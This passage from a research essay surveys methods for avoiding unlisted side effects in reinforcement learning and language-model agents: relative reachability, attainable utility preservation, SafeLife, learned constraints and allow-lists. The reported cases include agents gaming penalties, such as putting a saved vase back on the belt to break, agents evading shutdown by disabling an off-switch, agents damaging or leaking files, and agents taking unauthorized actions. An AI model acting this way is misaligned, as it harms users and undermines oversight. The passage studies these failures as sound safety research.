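| A crash between two other cars in MetaDrive | The cars were, but such crashes may have been rare | Probably little | Little |

A robot that reasoned this way about the vase, which carries no cost at level 1, would lean toward thinking its designers don't mind broken vases. It would be wrong about what a vase stands for, because Ray and colleagues include vases in the cost function at level 2.

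Evidence from several environments can correct it. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets a designer write a separate proxy for each environment and combines them, assuming that each proxy depends only on the true reward and its own environment. Suppose each level offers the same choice as Alice's map, with a vase in place of the lava and $\beta=1$. Leaving the vase out of the level 1 proxy favors "harmless" by 3.5 to 1. Penalizing it in the level 2 proxy favors "harmful" by about 15 to 1, so together they favor "harmful" by about 4 to 1. The method then plans with the average of the remaining candidates, so the robot would still have to be fairly sure that breaking a vase is harmful before it gave up much reward to spare one.

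The inference also assumes that designers leave things out only because they are indifferent or choose poorly among proxies, but people sometimes forget a hazard or omit a penalty to keep a task simple. Suppose Alice overlooks any given hazard 20% of the time, however skilled she is otherwise. At $\beta=5$, the odds that lava is harmless fall from 149 to 1 to about 5 to 1, and more skill can't raise them above that. A robot that allowed for forgetting would stay unsure about the vase for much longer, but it would also avoid many things its designer left off the list on purpose.

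The state of the world is also evidence of what people want. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, point out that a home is already arranged the way its owner likes it. If Alice has walked through a room for months and the vase in the middle is still whole, she probably avoids it on purpose. If an indifferent person would break it on half of all trips, ten trips without damage are about 1,000 times more likely if she cares about the vase than if she doesn't. For each possible reward, their algorithm simulates what Alice might have done before the robot arrived and calculates how likely the present state would be.

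In small gridworlds with hand-written features, this led the robot to walk around a vase that its reward didn't mention. It also learned to pick apples after seeing a basket with apples in it. But it broke another vase on the way to its own goal. That vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so it would have survived whether or not she cared about it, and the robot inferred almost nothing from its survival. When the robot didn't know where Alice had started, it also considered routes that would have broken the vase.

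This method would not help protect the free vase in Safety Gym. The vase is whole at the start of each episode because the program has just put it there, so its condition is no evidence that anyone has been taking care of it.

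## Penalties and learned constraints that do not name the harm

The robot in Shah and colleagues' gridworld had to infer from an unbroken vase that somebody cared about it. Side-effect penalties don't need that inference, because they lower an agent's reward when it makes a change that is hard to undo, whether or not anyone minds. Other methods learn the constraint from people, by watching what they do or asking them to label behavior as safe or unsafe. Neither approach requires a designer to list vases as a hazard, but in both, someone still chooses which features of the world the calculation includes. These methods usually don't protect against harms that those features don't capture.

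### Relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, start from two examples. A robot crossing a room shouldn't break a vase on the shortest path, but a robot making an omelette has to break eggs. Both changes are irreversible, so a strict rule against irreversible change would forbid the omelette. They subtract a penalty from the reward instead:

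$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\,d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1}).$$

Here $s'$ is the baseline state that the method compares with the actual state, $d$ measures the difference between them, and $\beta$ scales the penalty.

For $d$ they propose relative reachability. Number the possible states $x_1,\dots,x_n$, and let $\rho(x,y)$ be 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $y$ and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives lower values for longer trips.) Then

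$$d(s;s')=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max\{0,\ \rho(s',x_i)-\rho(s,x_i)\},$$

which is the share of all states that the agent could have reached from the baseline and now can't.

A room with ten floor cells and one vase that is either whole or broken has 20 states. Walking around incurs no penalty, because the robot can always walk back. Breaking the vase makes the ten states with a whole vase unreachable, so $d=0.5$. If the robot incurs this penalty once, and the path through the vase is worth 2 more reward than the detour, it takes the detour when $0.5\beta>2$, or $\beta>4$. If breaking eggs also halves the reachable states and an omelette is worth 50, the robot cooks as long as $\beta<100$. Any $\beta$ between 4 and 100 therefore gives the right behavior in both cases. But only the size of the reward distinguishes the eggs from the vase, so with $\beta$ in this range the robot would also smash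 the vase for a reward of 50.

Krakovna and colleagues chose relative reachability partly because a simpler measure, the difficulty of getting back to the baseline, gives the same maximum penalty for one broken vase as for a hundred. The relative reachability penalty rises with each broken vase, but in this room each one adds half as much as the one before. The first adds 0.5, the second 0.25 and the tenth about 0.001, so a robot that has already broken nine has almost no reason to spare the last.

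### Choosing the baseline

The obvious baseline for the penalty is the agent's starting state, but this choice also penalizes the agent for changes it didn't cause. In one of Krakovna and colleagues' gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry person. Eating the sushi is irreversible, so the agent takes it off the belt to stop the person from eating it.

Another baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start. This fixes the sushi problem but creates another. Suppose the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it falls and breaks. Without the agent the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counts as a deviation from the baseline. To avoid the penalty for that deviation, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

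The third option, stepwise inaction, compares the present state with the one that would have followed if the agent had skipped only its last action, so it penalizes each action only once. The method also has to simulate what happens next from both states, because a vase the agent has just put on a belt has not broken yet.

The table gives the results for discounted relative reachability. In the box environment, the shortest path to the goal pushes a box permanently into a corner, while a slightly longer path pushes it aside.

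| Baseline | Sushi | Vase on the belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Agent takes it from the person | Saved | Pushed aside |
| Nothing done since the start | Left alone | Saved, then put back to break | Pushed aside |
| Last action skipped | Left alone | Saved | Pushed aside |

The environments are tiny, and the agents had a perfect simulator for predicting the results of inaction. Krakovna and colleagues also picked $\beta$ separately for each penalty and environment, trying eight values and keeping the one that did best on a performance measure that included the side effect. A designer who could measure the side effect that way could put it on the list of hazards. So the results show that a suitable $\beta$ exists, but not that a designer would find it.

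Stepwise inaction has an acknowledged flaw. If an agent is driving on a winding road, doing nothing for a moment would cause a crash. The agent is not penalized for spilling coffee in the car, since the crash would have spilled it anyway.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure change by what it does to the agent's ability to pursue other goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary rewards $R_1,\dots,R_N$, which have nothing to do with the task. Let $Q_i(s,a)$ be the most that the agent could earn under $R_i$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\varnothing$ be the action of doing nothing. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) trains the agent on

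$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a)=R(s,a)-\lambda\,\frac{\sum_i|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}.$$

The designer fixes $\lambda$ in advance, unlike a Lagrangian multiplier.

Suppose one auxiliary goal rewards looking at a whole vase and another rewards standing at the window. If the robot does nothing, they are worth 10 and 6. Smashing the vase makes them worth 0 and 6, a change of 10 out of 16, or 0.625. Stepping around the vase makes them worth 10 and 5.6, a change of 0.025. With $\lambda=0.67$, the default in these experiments, the robot steps around the vase unless smashing it gains more than about 0.4 in extra reward.

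If the designer had to think of the vase goal, they would be listing hazards again. Surprisingly, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to stop the agent from pushing a crate into a corner in a gridworld like the box environment. Turner and colleagues argue that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once, so a few arbitrary goals can substitute for the one the designer forgot.

The formula counts gains as well as losses so that it penalizes the robot for avoiding shutdown. When the robot is about to be turned off, its auxiliary goals all have a value of zero, and disabling the off-switch raises those values. If the formula counted only losses, the robot could disable the switch without being penalized.

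A penalty that compares actions one step at a time can miss the harm of a robot disabling its off switch. Suppose an auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the robot stays on, with a discount of 0.996, so that staying on forever has a value of 250. If the robot disables the switch now, it gets 250. If it waits one step and then disables the switch, it gets 249. The penalty is the difference between these values, which is only 1, although the real difference between staying on and shutting down is 250. The version of attainable utility preservation (AUP) without a forward model failed the shutdown test for this reason, while a version that simulated nine steps ahead passed.

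That stronger version got the best outcome in all five gridworlds, which also included a person pacing back and forth and a pallet that the agent should leave alone. Relative reachability, with a baseline of doing nothing since the start, did so in three, and an agent without a penalty did so in two. Turner and colleagues expected relative reachability to pass all five if it used their baseline and counted gains in reachability as well as losses.

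### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) tests side effects in a more complex setting than a room with one vase. It is based on Conway's Game of Life, a grid in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. An agent earns reward for building patterns in marked squares or clearing away red cells. Fragile green patterns are often nearby, but damaging them doesn't affect the reward. The benchmark scores this damage separately by comparing the final grid with what would have happened without the agent. Wainwright and Eckersley insist that this score be kept out of training, because it would be trivial to teach an agent to avoid green cells by penalizing it for damaging them. SafeLife therefore measures unlisted harm directly, unlike the standard Safety Gym scores.

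They also tried a crude penalty on each cell that differed from the starting state. The scores below are fractions of the maximum, averaged over 100 levels.

| Task | Penalty per cell | Task performance | Damage to green | Change to yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, static world | 0 | 0.48 | 0.35 | None present |
| | 1 | 0.42 | 0.21 | None present |
| Clear patterns, static world | 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | None present |
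| | 1 | 0.70 | 0.19 | None present |
| Clear patterns, random growth | 0 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| | 1 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |

In the static worlds, the penalty helps somewhat. The last task also has yellow cells, which certain objects keep producing at random. Their change score is about 0.1 even if nobody touches them, and the agent without a penalty left them essentially alone. With a penalty of 0.5, damage to green cells fell a little, but the change to yellow cells rose tenfold. The agent destroyed new yellow cells because the penalty counts them as a departure from the starting state.

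This is the clearest measurement in this literature of a safety penalty that causes damage elsewhere, and it shows how much a score for one kind of harm can hide. It isn't quite displacement, because the penalty also covered yellow cells but had the wrong baseline. It is also debatable whether disturbing a pattern that regrows does any harm.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, then brought AUP to SafeLife. The worlds were too large for the old method, so they trained a small network to compress what the agent sees into a single number, using 100,000 steps of random wandering, and used that number as the only auxiliary reward. They compared the result with PPO without a penalty:

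- On an easy building task, AUP did 27.8% as much damage to green cells and earned more reward.
- With more green cells on the board, it did 63% as much damage and earned less reward.
- With random growth, it did 39% as much damage and earned 111% of the reward.
- On a clearing task, it removed only about a quarter of the damage, at equal reward.

An agent that was not told to protect green cells broke fewer of them, which supports the idea. But these agents were tested on the levels they had trained on, and damage tended to rise with the number of training levels. On two of the static tasks, the crude per-cell penalty protected the green cells better than AUP, although it earned less reward. Four or eight auxiliary rewards also did worse than one, which Turner and colleagues hadn't expected and couldn't explain. When they raised $\lambda$ well above its default, the agent stopped moving.

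Work on these penalties has continued on a smaller scale. *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) presents another method for SafeLife and stresses how hard it is to define a side-effect measure that applies in many settings. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) still uses the stepwise baseline, with values the agent estimates in imagined situations, and aims to penalize only negative effects.

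### Wanted changes and hidden lists

A penalty on change also penalizes the changes that people want. In an extreme case, Turner and colleagues' gridworlds, reaching the goal ends the episode, after which none of the auxiliary goals is worth anything. The scaled penalty for reaching the goal is therefore $\lambda$, which leaves a net reward of $1-\lambda$, and an agent with $\lambda$ above 1 never finishes. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering $\lambda$ until the agent does something useful. That may be the best available advice, but the designer can see when the agent becomes useful and may not see what it starts to break.

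Relative reachability also weighs all states equally, so a smudge that the robot can't wipe off a window gets the same penalty as a broken vase, 0.5 in the example above. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state a weight learned from people, which amounts to asking them for a list. If the state doesn't record whether the laptop works, the agent gets no penalty for breaking it. Similarly, Turner and colleagues suggest reusing goals from an agent's earlier training, such as handling vases, cleaning and making widgets. An agent with those goals would be careful about vases, messes and equipment, but probably less careful about the cat. I still prefer a list of goals to a list of hazards, since one goal such as cleaning covers many kinds of mess.

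Both measures also depend only on what the agent itself can still do, a limit that *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes for AUP. This matters most for software agents. If an assistant emails its user's password to a stranger, it can still do everything it could do before, so the penalty is close to zero even though the user can't undo the leak.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt AUP to language-model agents. They note that the original needs the best achievable value for every auxiliary goal, gives no principled way to choose $\lambda$, and provides no guarantee about how often harm occurs. Their version replaces the auxiliary goals with scores from several "overseers", which can be small language models. The penalty for an action is the total difference between its scores and those of a cautious baseline action.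 As the agent works, the method adjusts $\lambda$, much as a Lagrangian multiplier is adjusted during training, until the rate of observed harm settles at a chosen target.

One test of the penalty used text adventure games and five overseers, one each for harm, honesty, autonomy, fairness and trust. In one game, the agent without a penalty committed avoidable ethical violations at a rate of 21.5% and earned a reward of 54.0. With a target of 10%, the rate was 10.9% and the reward 49.0. With a target of 5%, the rate was 6.2% and the reward fell to 39.5, not far above the 35.0 that an agent earned by always taking the safest action.

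Five broad concerns cover far more than a list of objects would. But $\lambda$ rises only after a model detects a violation in one of the benchmark's 13 annotated categories. The guarantee also assumes that the baseline action is harmless and that every other action gets a different score from at least one overseer. If a harm changes no overseer's score, its penalty is zero at any $\lambda$, as it is for an event missing from an enumerated cost.

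### Inferring constraints from a detour

People reveal the constraints they follow when they give up reward to respect them. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges to a goal. The lower one is quicker, but in the real world a lion sits on it. The simulator has no lion, so an agent trained there takes the lower bridge. An agent that watches an expert take the longer way can conclude that something is wrong with the lower bridge, without knowing what.

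The method assumes that the designer knows the task reward and that the demonstrators obey the hidden constraints. It then alternates between two kinds of training:

1. The agent learns to earn as much reward as it can under the current guess at the constraints, using a Lagrangian method with a threshold close to zero.
2. A second network gives each state and action a number between 0 and 1, where 1 means permitted. Training raises this number for what the expert did and lowers it for what the agent did. The cost is 1 minus the number.
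3. The agent trains again under the new cost, and the cycle repeats until its behavior resembles the expert's.

Underneath is a formula for how likely a demonstration $\tau$ is if a set $C$ of actions is forbidden:

$$p(\tau\mid C)=\frac{e^{\beta r(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'\text{ allowed by }C}e^{\beta r(\tau')}}.$$

Forbidding a tempting path that the expert never took shrinks the sum and makes the expert's choice more likely.

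In the three-route house, suppose a person always carries the tray through the garden, and let $\beta=1$. The garden route has a reward of 7, compared with 10 for the route through the hazard zone and 9 for the route past the vases. With nothing forbidden, the chance of choosing the garden is about 3.5% per trip. Forbidding the hazard zone raises it to about 12%, and also forbidding the vase route raises it to nearly 100%. The robot can infer both constraints from a few trips, although nobody mentioned the vases.

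A fourth route goes through the study, where the robot would drag a laptop off a desk, and its reward is only 2. Forbidding this route raises the predicted probability of the garden route from 99.3% to 100%, so the demonstrations give almost no evidence for the constraint. Anwar and colleagues also add a training term that favors the fewest constraints that explain the demonstrations, so the study will probably stay open. If a later task makes the study the best route, the robot may well take it. The method learns to avoid a harm that no demonstration came near only if the demonstrator visibly gave up reward to avoid it. It can also forbid a route the demonstrator had no objection to, because a person who walks through the garden for the flowers looks exactly like one who is avoiding the vases.

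Anwar and colleagues found that the learned constraints carry over to agents with different bodies or rewards. This is useful, but the transferred constraints are still only those that the expert revealed.

### A safe set from people with different aims

Often nobody knows the demonstrators' rewards. Drivers, for example, have different destinations and tastes but share rules such as keeping their distance. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses only the fact that the demonstrations are safe. It describes each policy by its expected totals on a set of features. If two policies stay within a limit on expected cost, so does any random mixture of them. Every policy whose totals lie in the convex hull of the demonstrations' totals is therefore safe.

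Suppose the features are steps in the hazard zone and damage to vases, and three people's totals are (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The hull is the triangle with these points as its corners. A robot with totals of (0.5, 0.5) is safe. One with totals of (1, 1) might also be safe, but nothing proves it, so the method rules it out.

Here, unlike in the study example, the robot must avoid a harm that no demonstration came near, provided that the harm is a feature. If laptop damage is the third feature and every demonstrator scored zero on it, the robot may not cause any. Without that feature, the study route has the same totals as the garden, (0, 0), so the robot may take it. The proof of safety assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of the chosen features, which is false if laptop damage is a cost but not a feature.

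In a small world, the features can be the time spent in each state with each action. The robot may then do only what some demonstrator has done. This gives excellent protection but requires many demonstrations. Lindner and colleagues prove that the loss of reward goes to zero as optimal demonstrations accumulate. But if the true safe set has 100 corners, their bound requires about 15,000 demonstrations to reduce the chance of any loss on a new task to 5%. Such worst-case bounds are usually pessimistic, and in the paper's driving simulation the method learned safe behavior that carried over to new tasks.

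### Labels on whole trajectories

Recognizing a bad attempt at a hard task is often easier than demonstrating the task safely. Low and Kumar (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Learned Non-Markovian Safety Constraints*, therefore learn constraints from labels that mark a whole stretch of behavior as safe or unsafe. These labels also capture harms that build up. Wiping a wooden table with a wet cloth once is fine, but doing it fifty times ruins the table, and a cost that depends only on the current step can't represent this unless the state includes a count of the wipes.

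The network processes a trajectory step by step, using a memory of earlier steps, and gives each step a probability of being safe. The product of these probabilities is the probability that the whole trajectory is safe. Nine steps at 0.99 and one at 0.01 give about 0.9%, so a single bad step is enough to mark the trajectory as unsafe, and the network learns during training which step it was. The agent then maximizes reward while keeping the share of safe trajectories above a threshold.

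A person who labels runs doesn't need a list of hazards in advance, and can mark a run unsafe when the laptop hits the floor without ever having thought about laptops. Cost models for text are more limited, because their labelers work from fixed categories and usually see one answer at a time. The network can learn about the laptop only if the laptop falls in at least one labeled run. Low and Kumar take their runs from the earlier training of an unconstrained agent, so the runs show only what that agent did. In the three-route house, such an agent settles on the route through the hazard zone and passes the vases only while exploring. The constrained robot passes them all the time, but the network's training data may include few examples of what happens there. Low and Kumar recommend adding data as it comes in, which would fix this only after some vases had broken. Their labels came from a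 programmed rule, so the experiments don't show how much human labelers would notice.

Learned penalties still need a rule for how much reward the agent should give up. According to *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, Saisubramanian and colleagues learn a side-effect penalty from feedback, but reduce side effects only within a "slack", an allowed loss of task performance. In the three-route house, a robot with a slack of 1 could use the garden on at most a third of its trips, however much damage the other routes did, and would need a slack of 3 to use it every time. The 2026 paper reverses this priority, letting the agent pursue its own objective only among acceptable actions.

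### Allow-lists

An allow-list forbids everything that isn't on it. Yudkowsky recommended this approach when he proposed approving kinds of plan in advance, and Lindner and colleagues' safe set works in much the same way. If the designer of the three-route house permits only the garden, the robot earns 7 and does no harm. When only the zone is on the list of hazards, it earns 9.25 and does 3.25 units of harm. The robot gives up more reward under the allow-list as the world changes. If someone opens a new, safe corridor worth 9.5, the robot can't use it until the designer adds it to the list.

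Letting the agent ask its supervisor can reduce that drawback. Krakovna and colleagues describe a 2018 scheme by Shun Zhang, Edmund Durfee and Satinder Singh in which the agent may change certain features of the world and asks its supervisor before changing others. But here too, someone has to define the features.

For agents that work on a computer, the natural allow-list is the project folder. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42% of the reports, there was harm outside the project, to system files, personal files or secrets such as passwords. Confining the agent to the folder would have prevented much of that harm but made no difference in most of the reports. It would also have broken ordinary work, since programs read settings from elsewhere and package managers write to shared directories. Letting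 the agent read but not write outside the folder would avoid some of these problems, but the agent could still leak passwords.

An allow-list can also come from the user's request, which permits some actions and not others. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tests whether 11 language models stay within such limits on 201 email, calendar and ticket tasks. In 15.2% of runs, the agent took an unauthorized action, such as contacting the wrong person. The rate was 38.8% when the request was ambiguous and averaged 8.4% otherwise. Among models that finished a similar share of tasks, the rate differed by a factor of 4.7. An ambiguous request is a poor allow-list because it doesn't specify which recipient or file the user meant. An agent that stopped to ask every time would be safer but slower.

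*RLVP* (2026) penalizes careless procedure. Its rules tell an agent to check a precondition before acting, to read something before changing it, and not to repeat a request that was just refused. In one benchmark, the added penalty cut harmful actions about sixfold compared with training on outcomes alone, although the small model rarely solved the tasks either way. The training still penalizes only breaches of the listed rules, but a rule to read a file before overwriting it protects any file, including those no designer thought to name.
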